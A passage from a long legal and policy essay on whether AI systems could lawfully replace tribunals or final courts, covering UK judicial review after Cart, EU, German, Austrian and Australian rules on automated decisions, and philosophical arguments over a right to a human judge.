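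*Virtual Insanity*, a post on the Canadian law blog Double Aspect, applies these ideas to machines and cites *Crevier* for the principle that access to judicial review is part of the rule of law. The post suggests that if Parliament authorised a machine to make and apply binding rules, courts might treat this as an abdication of legislative power, since a machine cannot answer to Parliament. If an official handed a decision to a machine and nobody could work out the basis for the result, courts should give the result little weight or forbid the arrangement. Otherwise, an opaque system could have the effect of an ouster clause without any legislature having enacted one.

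All three court cases were about bodies whose decisions the ordinary courts could review. The reasoning in those cases would apply readily to an AI that replaced a tribunal. It is less clear whether that reasoning would apply to an AI that replaced the highest court, and the judges deciding that question would be ruling on their own replacement.

### How Parliament ended most *Cart* claims

British courts do not always insist on review. If the First-tier Tribunal refuses a claimant permission to appeal, she can ask the Upper Tribunal for it, but she cannot appeal if the Upper Tribunal also refuses. In *Cart* (2011), the Supreme Court considered whether a claimant could instead seek judicial review of the Upper Tribunal's refusal.

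The statute describes the Upper Tribunal as a "superior court of record", and High Court judges can sit in it. The justices held that this status did not put it beyond review. But they did not want the High Court to re-examine every refusal, so they allowed review only if a case raised an important point of principle or practice, or if there was another compelling reason to hear it. Lady Hale was concerned that, without review, the Upper Tribunal might become the final interpreter of the law in its field and could repeat a mistake for years with no outsider able to notice. This concern applies more strongly to an AI reviewer, which might decide every case of a certain type.

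The government later appointed an independent panel, chaired by Lord Faulks, to consider reforms to judicial review. In 2021 the panel reported that only 12 of 5,502 *Cart* claims (0.22%) had succeeded, and recommended abolishing them. Critics pointed out that the panel had looked for successes in published judgments but divided by all the claims. Successful claims often produced no published judgment, because once the High Court gave permission for a claim, it would cancel the Upper Tribunal's refusal unless somebody asked for a hearing. The government then estimated the success rate at about 3.4%.

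It argued that even the higher figure did not justify the judges' time. A successful claimant, after all, had won only another chance at an appeal. But most of these claims concerned immigration or asylum, where a wrong decision can send someone back to persecution. Neither rate measures how often the Upper Tribunal was wrong, because both leave out errors that the High Court missed or that nobody challenged.

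Parliament ended most of these claims in the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022, which inserted section 11A into the Tribunals, Courts and Enforcement Act 2007. The section makes the Upper Tribunal's refusal of permission to appeal final and, evidently in response to *Anisminic*, provides that an error in reaching the decision does not take the tribunal outside its powers. A legal error, however serious, is therefore no longer enough for review. There are exceptions if the tribunal had no valid application before it, was not properly constituted, acted in bad faith or fundamentally breached natural justice (the requirement of a fair procedure). In 2023 the High Court in *Oceana* and the Court of Appeal in *LA (Albania)* both gave effect to the section.

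British judges will therefore let review end below the Supreme Court if Parliament is clear enough. But by the time section 11A applies, a claimant has already had a decision from an independent tribunal, and judges have twice refused her permission to appeal. When an appeal does go ahead, the Upper Tribunal's decision can still be taken to the Court of Appeal, so a question of law can also reach a court outside the tribunal system that way.

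If an AI took over the permission decisions under the same clause, the exceptions would fit it badly. "Properly constituted" might cover a court that ran the wrong version of the software, and natural justice might cover a system that never received half of the claimant's evidence. But bad faith normally depends on a person's motives. A model that consistently misread one regulation would fall under none of the exceptions, and it could refuse permission in every case that might have exposed the mistake.

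### What restrains a court with no court above it

Final courts seldom leave an important case to one judge. A panel such as the seven justices in *Privacy International* helps most when its members make different mistakes, so an AI court would need several different systems rather than copies of one model. Copies would disagree only because the model selects text partly at random, though their disagreement might still be a useful warning that the case was close.

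Judges who disagree can publish a dissent, which gives later courts a worked-out alternative. When the US Supreme Court approved racial segregation in 1896, Justice Harlan dissented alone, and in 1954 the court reached the same conclusion about schools as he had. A language model could write a dissent in every case, perhaps a better one than most judges would write, but these dissents would supply arguments without showing which decisions were doubtful. A human dissent helps show this, partly because judges do not write one every time, and it means that someone who heard the argument and had a vote was not persuaded.

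Published reasons would help restrain an AI reviewer's interpretations of law, even though the reasons may not describe what determined its result. Lawyers can criticise the interpretation that binds later cases, and legislators can replace it, whatever process produced it. Reasons would do less to restrain an AI's findings of fact, because the result might depend on a detail of the file that the reasons never mention.

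Legislation is probably the restraint that would transfer best to an AI reviewer. Parliament used section 11A to reverse most of the effect of *Cart*, and it could also reverse an AI's interpretation of a benefit regulation without having to prove the AI wrong. But as *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* acknowledges, the courts then have the last word on what the new statute means. An AI reviewer that misread the old regulation might also misread the new one. Legislating also takes time, and legislators rarely do it for one losing party.

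An ordinary statute may not be enough to reverse a court's interpretation of a written constitution. In 1895 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax, and Congress could not securely impose another until the Sixteenth Amendment took effect in 1913. An amendment could also overrule or abolish an AI reviewer, but it could take just as long. An AI that interpreted the constitution would therefore be far harder to correct than one that decided benefit claims.

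Senior judges are hard to remove by design. In Britain, both Houses of Parliament must ask the monarch to remove one, which they have done only once, in 1830, to remove the Irish judge Jonah Barrington. No US Supreme Court justice has lost office through impeachment. This security lets judges rule against the government without fearing for their jobs. A department that could switch off its AI reviewer might be tempted to replace it after losing several cases and describe the change as routine maintenance.

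An AI reviewer would therefore need more protection from removal than software normally has. A body independent of the government could choose the model and operate it for a fixed term, and the law could require a public hearing before any change during that term. Even then, choosing a model would be like appointing an entire court at once. Governments usually fill courts one seat at a time, so that no single choice or mistake determines every decision.

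### Suing a judge who used AI

People who lose in court usually cannot make the judge pay damages for a mistake. In August 2026, a federal court in Nevada applied this rule to an allegation about AI in *Phillips v. Parlade*. Yona reports in *No Can Sue* that the claimant, T. Matthew Phillips, was a lawyer licensed in California who represented himself. He sued Mari Parlade, a state judge, because he believed she had used AI to decide motions in his family court case.

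American judges have absolute immunity from claims for damages over their judicial acts, unless they act entirely without jurisdiction. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*, reports Phillips's argument that a judge who relied "wholly" on AI had handed over her duties and lost this protection. Phillips reasoned that a ruling involving no human judgment was not the act of a judge.

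Judge Gloria Navarro disagreed and dismissed the claim. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* explains that courts look at the kind of act involved, asking whether it is a normal part of a judge's job, took place in chambers, and concerned a case before the judge in her official role. Issuing a decision in a pending case clearly qualifies as a judicial act. Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI, or whether a judge may. The case was also a weak test of the argument, since the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* had required Phillips to explain why the court should not restrict his future lawsuits.

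The ruling makes little difference to final courts, because fear of personal liability never restrained their judges. Immunity exists so that judges can decide against powerful people without worrying about being sued, and it is easier to defend when the loser can appeal. An appeal judge can correct a trial court's decision that a machine wrote. But the losing party in a final court would have no legal remedy, even if the judges had read nothing before signing, because the decision is final and the judges are immune. Phillips sued only the judge, so his case does not settle whether a company that supplied an AI reviewer would have any immunity.

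### Whether automation would freeze the law

Final courts also correct themselves. The House of Lords announced in 1966 that it would depart from its earlier decisions when it seemed right, and the UK Supreme Court has kept that power. Courts often change course because their members change. None of the justices who approved segregation in 1896 was still on the US Supreme Court when it ruled against school segregation in 1954.

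In *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, Crootof (2019) fears that automation would weaken this process. Human judges absorb changes in society during their careers and then retire. A program trained on past decisions will keep applying old attitudes until somebody retrains it. Officials may put that off because retraining costs money, existing systems depend on the program, and some interest groups like its results. Crootof compares the outcome to a "technological deep state" that resists the policies of a newly elected government.

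The people who write the software may also build a contestable interpretation of the law into it without anyone noticing. Crootof describes an experiment in which groups of programmers automated the enforcement of New York speed limits. For the same driving, programs written to follow the letter of the law issued an average of 498 tickets, while those written to follow its intent issued 1.5. Somebody has to choose between such readings, and a choice made in code attracts less attention than one made in a statute or a judgment.

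Crootof mainly discusses courts in which humans and AI work together, and she doubts that the humans would prevent this. They are meant to step in when a case is unusual, but if society has changed, the program's unfair results will be common and will look like the system working normally. Judges may also trust the program too much or lose the skills needed to question it. She thinks the danger is at least as great if no human takes part.

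Crootof does see some value in fixed rules. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens, and a society might likewise want to make certain protections hard to change. But those who set up the system would bind later generations as well as themselves, and she notes that they are often companies with a product to sell.

Crootof's argument needs some revision for current language models. A court can give a model a new statute or judgment along with the case file, and the model can apply it without retraining. Developers also release new versions every few months, so the law an AI reviewer applies might change too easily. Crootof's worry would apply if the court kept one version for years. But if it accepted every update, the same claim might fail in March and succeed in June because the supplier had changed the model's training,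 with no judgment to explain the difference.

According to Crootof, Eugene Volokh, a law professor who expects people to keep a role in developing the law, has suggested replacing AI judges every three years so that they reflect changing attitudes. A fixed schedule would avoid both never updating them and updating them constantly. Before each replacement, the court could run the new version on a large set of old cases and publish every result that changed. Some changes would correct plain errors. In others, both results would be defensible, and whoever approved the new version would be choosing between two interpretations of the law, much as a final court does when it overrules itself.

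## Where current law places the final decision

The Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to refuse a British benefit claim on behalf of the Secretary of State, but an officer must be responsible for operating it. The claimant can then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, and the Act contains no matching provision for a computer to hear the appeal. Laws elsewhere in Europe and in Australia divide the work in roughly the same way, allowing software to make the first decision and leaving the review to people. They differ in how firmly they require human review, and some of the firmest statements are in non-binding documents.

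### European rules on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, binds public authorities and courts in every member state. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The exceptions cover contracts, consent, and cases where a statute authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. A government would normally rely on the exception for statutes.

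When a decision is based on a contract or consent, the article guarantees the person at least the right to give her view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. It is unclear whether a statute must provide the same safeguards, because the paragraph that lists them does not mention statutes. The Austrian government acknowledges this doubt in its explanatory notes to a recent bill (Parlament Österreich, *Erläuterungen*).

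The human who intervenes need not be independent either, so an official who reconsidered a benefit claim for her own department would qualify. Taken alone, Article 22 would let a member state authorise an AI reviewer by statute if the statute contained suitable safeguards. The main obstacle is the separate right to a fair hearing before an independent tribunal.

A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a human signs it. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to banks. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the score itself is an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily when refusing credit. The same reasoning could apply to a judge who routinely signed an AI system's drafts. *Germany*, a chapter on that country's administrative law (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), reports a criticism of the ruling: it is fairly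 easy to establish whether a human took part, but it may be hard to prove how much the human relied on the machine. Proving this would be harder still with judges, because their deliberations are usually secret.

The EU's AI Act is also binding, but many of its duties have not yet started. AI systems are high-risk under the Act if they are meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts, or if public authorities use them to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. The Act permits high-risk systems, but their suppliers must test them, document them, and design them so that people can reject an output or stop the system. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law in the Digital Omnibus package took effect in July and postponed them to 2 December 2027.

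The Act's clearest statement about judges is in recital 61, part of the preamble. Under that recital, AI may support judges but should not replace them, and the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps courts interpret the articles but cannot create a duty that the articles lack, and no article forbids an AI judge. The high-risk list covers systems that "assist" a judicial authority, so a supplier might even argue that the list excludes a system that replaces the judge. A court would probably use the recital to reject that argument, because accepting it would leave the most drastic use with the fewest controls. The system would then count as high-risk, and somebody would have to be able to override it. But only the recital suggests that a person must make the decision in the first place.

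Since leaving the EU, Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows software to make significant decisions alone if the person affected can learn about the decision, comment on it, have a human intervene and contest it. The conditions are tighter for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health records. Software could therefore decide a PIP claim by itself only with the claimant's explicit consent, or with legal authority and for reasons of substantial public interest. The Act counts a decision as automated if no human was meaningfully involved, which should stop a department from avoiding the safeguards by having an official click "approve".

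### Germany automates what a court can decide again

Germany has allowed fully automated administrative decisions since 2017, under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act. A separate law must authorise automation for that type of decision, and the authority must have neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation". An authority has discretion if it may choose between several lawful outcomes, and a margin of appreciation if the courts accept, within limits, its judgment on whether a legal condition is met. Courts can review only part of either kind of decision. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report one interpretation, that lawmakers wanted to limit automation to simple decisions that courts could review in full.

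A human judge who hears a challenge can therefore reconsider every point of fact and law. As the earlier arithmetic showed, her review can reduce errors even if she is less accurate than the machine.

The test does not exclude every difficult decision from automation. A statute may require an "overriding public interest". Courts fully review the meaning of that phrase, so the authority has no margin of judgment, but software may have difficulty applying it. Some scholars would exclude such decisions too, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find no support for this in the history of the section. "Social support" in MM's case is a similar phrase. A German benefit claim would come under the social code, which allows automation unless something about the individual case requires an official. That wording leaves more room for automation as technology improves, and for disagreement about which cases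 need a person.

Authorities must consider any relevant facts a person reports that the automated procedure would miss. Taxpayers can request human attention in a special section of the tax return. Tax offices also use software to select unusual returns for manual checks, using secret criteria. Outside taxation, there has been little full automation. The chapter's only practical examples under section 35a are public broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration.

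Bavaria's digital law of 2022 goes further by not excluding discretionary decisions. Instead, it requires authorities to check regularly that their algorithms are appropriate and objective, and to offer advice and hearings in non-digital form.

### Austria's new law and its critics

Austrian law has so far required a human to approve every written administrative decision. On 23 September 2026, the Nationalrat, the lower house of parliament, voted to allow fully automated ones, according to *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (APA-OTS, 2026), a release from parliament's press service. The next day, *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* ("Austria allows decisions without humans"; Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the upper house still had to consent, but that this was expected to be a formality. The law takes effect at the end of the day on which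 the government officially publishes it.

Parlament Österreich's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert*, a government bill, mostly lets the highest authority in each field choose which matters to automate. A matter must be suitable for automation, given its facts, its legal questions and the state of technology. The authority must also keep a "determining influence" over the process, which requires at least an adequate technical understanding of the system, a documented trial before use, the ability to intervene, and continuing checks. Each automated decision must carry a notice that no human approved it.

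An authority can meet these conditions fairly easily with rule-based software, because it approves the rules and they fix every result in advance. Nobody can fix every result in advance with a system that learns from data, so Parlament Österreich's notes require the authority to have enough information to make a well-founded prediction of the results. The system generally may not keep learning by itself while in use, and any adaptation to new law needs fresh approval and another trial. These rules would reduce the risk that a supplier's update changes the outcome of cases unnoticed, provided the trials are large enough to reveal the change.

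A person who receives an automated decision has two weeks to file an objection, called a *Vorstellung*. She need not give reasons or claim that the decision is wrong. The objection cancels the decision, and if the authority decides again, a human must make the new decision. She can then challenge that decision in an administrative court. The bill also excludes full automation from the part of the procedure act that deals with legal remedies.

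The right to object lets a person put her case to someone without first going to court. The objection cancels a correct decision as easily as a wrong one, so, contrary to the dilemma, the right does not depend on a belief that officials decide better.

Ministers have tried to reassure critics about the bill's scope. APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026) reports that Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, told a parliamentary committee that only mass decisions, such as those on similar grant applications, would qualify for automation. A ministry official added that AI would not weigh evidence. The bill contains neither limit. In its notes, the government treats standardised mass procedures as the obvious candidates but accepts that an authority might also automate some discretionary decisions if it can settle in advance how to use its discretion.

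The digital rights group epicenter.works had objected to an earlier draft. Writing for the group, Kneidinger and Lohninger (2026) argued in *KI in der Verwaltung, Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, Verwaltungsstrafgesetz, Änderung (89/ME)* that parliament was handing the most important choice to the administration, and that nobody could tell what a "determining influence" over a learning system would mean. They wanted an independent body to examine every system before use, because authorities would otherwise be checking themselves. They cited error rates of 17% to 33% for specialist legal AI tools, but these figures come from tests in 2024, and newer systems may do better.

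Their most persuasive objection is that appeals look for mistakes in single cases and may miss a fault that affects all of them. The *Vorstellung* has the same weakness, because each person who objects gets a new decision from a human while the system can go on making the same mistake for everyone else. The continuing checks are therefore important, but the bill sets no minimum frequency for them. Klagsverband (2026), an anti-discrimination association, had asked for fixed intervals and suggested using statistics to detect unequal treatment.

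Other critics wanted to know who would answer for a mistake. ÖRAK, the Austrian bar association, thought a human should bear final responsibility, whereas the draft assigned decisions only to "the authority". Austria's Green party (Grüne, 2026) complained that nobody in the committee could say which AI systems authorities would use, where they would run or who would control them. In an open letter, epicenter.works criticised the final bill for not excluding areas where fundamental rights are especially at stake.

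The draft also contained a right to refuse automation, which the bill replaced with the right to object afterwards. Kneidinger and Lohninger had doubted the value of a right to refuse, because people might give it up to avoid a longer wait for a human. Under the bill, people can see the automated decision before choosing whether to object. But they have only two weeks to do so, while the authority has two months to cancel or change the decision on its own initiative.

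### Whether a decision needs a mind behind it

Austria's Constitutional Court had accepted computer-made decisions in principle by 1987. According to Parlament Österreich's notes, it held that a valid decision need not come from any particular person's act of will, but the authority named on the document must have caused the decision and be able to control how the computer produces it. The court was concerned with legal protection. Austrians challenge the administration mainly by challenging its formal decisions, so the legislature may not deny the status of a formal decision to a document that determines someone's rights.

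The Federal Court of Australia took a different view in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The tax office had sent Mr Pintarich a letter indicating that a lump sum would settle his debt, including the interest. He borrowed the money and paid on time, but the office later claimed more interest. An official had entered details into a template, apparently without checking the letter the computer produced.

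The court held, by two to one, that the tax office had not decided to waive the interest. A decision required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion, and no official had gone through the mental process. Justice Kerr dissented, saying that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation and that an authority should not be able to send such a letter and then disown it.

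The majority's test protects an authority from commitments it never meant to make. But it could harm people who want to challenge a refusal. A federal statute on judicial review applies mainly to "decisions", and a fully automated refusal might not count as one because it involves no mental process. The majority regarded the facts as unusual and did not expect the ruling to have such wide effects.

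Australia's social security and migration statutes treat a computer's output as the decision of the responsible official or minister. General reform has been slower. The government began consulting on a common framework in November 2024, after a royal commission had investigated an automated debt scheme. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will require many organisations to disclose when they use computer programs in decisions that significantly affect people, but this duty will not settle whether a program's output is itself a decision.

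American courts focus more on the agency's explanation than on anyone's state of mind. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, they set aside agency actions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Since the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* ruling on car safety rules, they have expected an agency to examine the relevant evidence and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. Like British courts, they are also reluctant to accept reasons that the agency thinks of only after the decision. An agency that uses an opaque system can explain why it chose the system, how it tested it and how often the system makes mistakes, but it may be unable to explain why the system refused a particular applicant.

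An explanation of the system may be enough for a general policy. Courts have long accepted computer models of air pollution, for example, if the agency could justify its assumptions and methods. But an agency that refuses one person's claim must usually give reasons specific to that person. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* favors deferring to a proper audit, which would make the review of individual decisions more like the review of pollution models. Even a claimant who won might gain little, because the agency could usually run the same system again and write a fuller explanation.

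### Whether a judge must be a person

A parliament could copy the Australian technique and treat an AI system's output as the judgment of a court. In many countries this would raise a constitutional question, because the constitution gives judicial power to judges.

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, entrusts judicial power to "the judges", makes them independent and generally protects permanent judges from dismissal. The state may not take a case away from the judge assigned to it by law, and anyone whose rights a public authority violates can go to court. None of these provisions expressly requires a judge to be human, but rules on dismissal and retirement make little sense for software, and the German Judiciary Act allows only German citizens with the necessary legal qualifications to become judges.

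German courts would very probably reject an AI reviewer created by ordinary statute, because the Basic Law's provisions on judges assume that they are people. A defender of AI courts could argue that a judge is whatever decides cases independently and according to law alone, since courts do apply old constitutional words to new things, but this argument treats those provisions as an accident of history. If the courts rejected the AI reviewer, its supporters would need a constitutional amendment. Opponents could argue that even an amendment would violate human dignity, and the Basic Law forbids amendments that do so.

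Bremen's 1947 state constitution contains the sentence "Man outranks technology and machines". Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer connect it with a more modest idea than the wording suggests, that people should be free to choose whether to deal with the administration electronically.

Austria's constitution entitles people to the judge whom a fixed allocation plan names for their case. According to Parlament Österreich's notes on a bill, an administrative court's decision must therefore reveal who decided it. The same bill drops the approving official's name from many administrative decisions, so the government evidently distinguishes these from court decisions. The need for an identifiable judge alone would not exclude an AI, since a court could publish its software's version number. Fixed allocation exists to stop anyone from choosing a judge to suit the case, and publishing the version might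 serve that purpose well. However, the constitution also requires administrative judges to have a legal education and years of professional experience, which assumes that the judge is a person.

Britain's statutes on judicial appointments are also written for human appointees, but Parliament could change them by ordinary legislation. The European Convention on Human Rights would still entitle people to an "independent and impartial tribunal" in disputes about their civil rights, which can include disputes about benefits. The Convention does not specify that tribunal members must be human, and the European Court of Human Rights seems not to have decided the point.

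Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argued in a 2025 report to the General Assembly that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal requires access to a human judge. A special rapporteur is an independent expert, so her reading of human rights law may persuade courts but does not bind them. UNESCO's December 2025 guidelines on AI in courts and tribunals, which are also advisory, call for human oversight.

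Courts can make stricter rules for their own judges. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, barred the state's district courts from using AI tools to reach findings, orders or judgments. This policy is binding on judges there, unlike the international guidelines. But because it is only a policy, the High Court could relax it without a constitutional amendment.

### Decisions that no person has checked

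One kind of automated decision in Austria cannot be appealed. When authorities do not know who committed a minor offence, they can send an "anonymous penalty" to someone who probably does. Parlament Österreich's bill lets software issue these penalties. If nobody pays within four weeks, the penalty lapses and the authority must look into the facts and search for the offender. If somebody pays, the authority must drop the matter for good. The software's decision therefore becomes final only if somebody accepts it by paying, although some innocent people will presumably pay to avoid the trouble.

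German courts automate a similar kind of offer. A creditor can apply for a payment order, and section 689 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows a court to process the application by machine. The court does not examine whether the debt exists. A debtor who objects in time gets ordinary proceedings before a judge. If the debtor keeps ignoring the court's letters, the creditor gets an order that can be enforced like a judgment. An automated court process can thus produce a final result, but only when the debtor does not dispute the claim, so the software never has to decide who is right.

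Austria's new administrative decisions will become final in the same way. If the recipient does not object within two weeks, the decision normally stands, even if the authority skipped the required trial or checks. Officials will inspect a sample of decisions and can correct an error in the recipient's favour at any time, but a human may never look at most recipients' cases.

Each of these laws guarantees a person the opportunity for human review if an AI system rejects her challenge. If she does not use it, she may be bound by a decision that no human has read.

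## Whether people are owed a human judge or the better decision

Most of these laws let a person who challenges an automated decision take the matter to a human. Lawmakers could treat this as a precaution to drop once machines decide better than humans, or as something the state owes people however good machines become. Their choice depends on whether they care only that decisions are accurate or also that they are legitimate. A decision is legitimate if the right body made it in an acceptable way, so that the loser has some reason to accept it even if she thinks it is wrong.

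Suppose a council pays a £1,500 hardship grant to people who have lost their jobs. Its published policy gives them 28 days to claim, with an exception only for people in hospital. Ruth rings the council's helpline, and an adviser tells her she can wait for a letter from her old employer before claiming. The letter is slow to arrive, so she claims nine days late. An official listens to a recording of the call and considers making an exception, but refuses because the council has turned down everyone else who claimed late.

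Nobody disputes the facts, but two principles of British public law conflict. An authority should apply its published policy consistently. It should also keep a clear promise that someone has relied on, unless the public interest justifies breaking it. Suppose most lawyers think consistency justifies breaking the promise here, so the refusal is lawful. It is also harsh, since Ruth did what the council told her she could do. She seeks judicial review, and an AI reviewer hears her claim.

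### The better-decision argument

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, made the best-known argument against a right to a human judge in his 2020 article *A Right to a Human Decision*. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, summarises and defends it in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024).

People take part in every machine decision, because they choose the system's data and goals. As Cox explains, Huq therefore concludes that a right to a human decision must mean a right to human judgement after the machine has dealt with the individual case.

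Huq then considers the usual reasons for wanting a human at that moment, including accuracy, fairness, explanation and dignity, and finds that human decisions often lack these qualities too. Police officers stop people without explaining why, and the US Supreme Court usually gives no reasons when it declines to hear a case. Officials can be biased, and a machine may have learned its own bias from their past decisions, but people can in principle correct the machine's bias mathematically. A claimant may also find it more humiliating to have a powerful stranger hurry through her failings than to have software do it.

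Huq concludes that people should get whichever decision serves these values better. If a machine serves those values badly, the government should improve it, since a human reviewer may be no more reliable.

Coglianese argues that the machine's decisions must be accurate and well calibrated, and must also respect due process, privacy and equality. He thinks this requires designing the system carefully, testing it before use and auditing it repeatedly.

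On this view, Ruth cannot validly complain merely because software upheld the refusal. She would have a valid complaint if the developers had never tested the system on cases involving broken promises, or if it had ignored the recording. The remedy could then be to correct the system and rerun her case, without involving a judge. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, whom Cox quotes, think Huq would replace challenges to individual decisions with challenges to the system's overall calibration. If they are right, Ruth could prove that the system was faulty and still not get her grant.

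Coglianese expects that people may one day demand a right to a machine's decision. He points out that eBay settles some disputes automatically, and customers who use this service are apparently more likely to return than those who never have a dispute. But Ruth can't switch to another council the way a dissatisfied eBay customer can shop elsewhere. It would take experiments to find out whether claimants feel better treated by a person.

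Huq allowed that machines might do worse than people at fundamental value choices. Ruth's case requires choosing between consistency and a promise, which is arguably a small choice of this kind, so he might have left it to a judge. Cox doubts that this exception will last, because it depended partly on what machines could not do in 2020, and language models can now write plausible moral arguments and judgments. Without the exception, Ruth would be owed a human judge under the better-decision argument only if humans decided such cases better.

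### Whether the right answer needs the right reasons

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Ebrahimi Afrouzi rejects AI judges even on the assumption that they could be perfectly accurate. He imagines a Martian who knows where every particle is and uses physics to predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. A syntax monster makes the same predictions from patterns in existing texts. Suppose the Martian replaces the judge and orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the Martian can say only that the particles were arranged so that a human judge would have written this order. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably chuckle and leave without paying.

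Tom wanted a reason that could justify the order, such as a rule about debts, and the Martian did not try to give him one. The syntax monster could replace an economist without this problem, because market forecasts rest on causes and correlations. But people expect a court to reach the right result on the right kind of basis. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks AI systems also work from correlations, so making them more accurate would not solve the problem. Even if the AI reviewer upheld Ruth's refusal in the same words as a good judge, he would object that its paragraphs on consistency were not the basis of the result.

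The law professor Eugene Volokh would require an AI judge to give persuasive reasons for its decision, but not to explain how it reached that decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that many cases have no right answer until a court gives one. In his view, the court's answer then counts as right partly because the court used a defensible procedure, and a procedure that weighs reasons is easier to defend than one that extrapolates from texts. This reply has some force in Ruth's case, because a language model could argue as persuasively for paying her as for refusing.

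His standard is deliberately low. A decision meets it if some rule, precedent or value, even a bad one, was part of its basis. A judge's decision to apply the 28-day limit mechanically would meet it, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that even a tyrant's decision made on a whim would.

His claim that no AI system could meet this standard is the doubtful step. He assumes that AI judges would only predict what humans would decide or approve of. This describes one of his main examples well, software that learns from human moderators which posts to remove. It is less clearly true of a language model that writes out the rule about promises before reaching a conclusion, because the text of the rule then affects the result.

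Ebrahimi Afrouzi could answer that the rule affects the result only by making some words more likely than others. But a critic could describe a judge's reasoning in the same way, as electrical activity in her brain. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that an algorithm can be reduced to what happens in its circuits, whereas conscious reasoning can't be reduced to brain activity, even though he had said that his argument assumed nothing about how brains work. Many philosophers also dispute his claim about conscious reasoning.

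Juries worry him more, because they give no reasons for their verdicts. He suggests that each juror at least votes for a reason, but he isn't sure this is enough, and he may have to limit his argument to trials without juries. He also accepts that, if his argument is right, some existing practices are wrong, including automated payment orders like those in Germany.

### What the process adds

*The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2023) defines the rule of law narrowly, as requiring that laws be general, public, clear and reasonably stable, and that officials apply them as announced. Machines seem well suited to serve this value, and human judges often fall short of it. Tasioulas cites a study of US asylum cases, randomly assigned to judges, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Cass Sunstein, a law professor, argues that an algorithm would treat identical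 cases identically. A language model might not, unless its operator removes the randomness in how it selects text.

Tasioulas distinguishes conforming to a rule from complying with it. A decision conforms if it is the one the rule requires. A decision-maker complies if she also takes the rule into account and lets it guide her. An AI reviewer might conform in every case without ever complying.

Tasioulas argues that this difference could matter because people often care how a decision is made. Someone choosing a life partner has reason to make her own choice, even if her parents or a government data analyst would choose better. In law, he ties the importance of process to rational autonomy, the capacity to step back from one's inclinations, weigh reasons and act on the result. Lawmakers respect this capacity by making clear laws that people can plan around, and officials respect it by applying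 those laws. He asks whether a decision-maker must have rational autonomy to respect it fully in others. He thinks the AI systems under discussion lack it, because they do not set their own goals or judge whether the goals they are given are worth pursuing.

Ruth's autonomy is at stake because she made her plans around what the adviser told her. But if the AI reviewer gave the same judgment as a human, she could plan her life around either, so it is hard to say what she would lose. The loss would have to lie in her relationship with whoever judged her, and people do care about such relationships. The example of choosing a partner gives limited support, though, because it concerns making one's own choice, and Ruth does not decide her own case whether a human or an AI hears it.

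A passage from Plato that opens the chapter is closer to Ruth's situation. It contrasts doctors who prescribe to slaves without listening or explaining with a doctor who questions his free patients, teaches them and gets their consent before treating them. She might reasonably want to be treated like the free patients. But an AI reviewer could also ask questions and explain itself, perhaps more patiently than an overloaded tribunal, so the comparison does not clearly favour a human. Tasioulas himself does not claim that concerns about process settle whether to allow automated decisions.

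The legal scholars Eden Sarid and Omri Ben-Zvi argue that giving reasons respects a person's agency. Reasons would help Ruth decide what to do next. If she lost because consistency outweighed the promise, she could appeal on that point or ask her councillor to change the policy. If she lost because the adviser's words were too vague, she could point to a clearer passage in the recording. She would waste her effort if the AI reviewer's stated reasons had little to do with its result, as she would if a judge's opinion left out what had decided the case.

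### Judges who are unsure what they ought to do

People who demand an explanation usually want the reasons that justify a decision to match those that produced it. Critics say opaque machines can't offer this match, and conclude that humans should decide wherever the state owes people reasons. Cox replies that a judge may be unable to offer it either, even if she has no hidden prejudice and understands her own mind, because of normative uncertainty, her doubt about what she ought to do. According to Cox, even conscientious judges often leave this doubt out of their explanations.

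Suppose Ruth's judge is torn equally between two theories of what judges should do. One tells her to uphold a consistent policy, and the other to enforce the promise. Each theory treats its own answer as obvious and the opposite answer as a serious wrong. She could give any of three rulings:

| Ruling | If consistency should win | If the promise should win |
|---|---|---|
| Uphold the refusal, because the council applied its policy consistently | Right | Seriously wrong |
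| Cancel the refusal, because the council broke its promise | Seriously wrong | Right |
| Uphold the refusal, because a coin came down tails | Seriously wrong | Seriously wrong |

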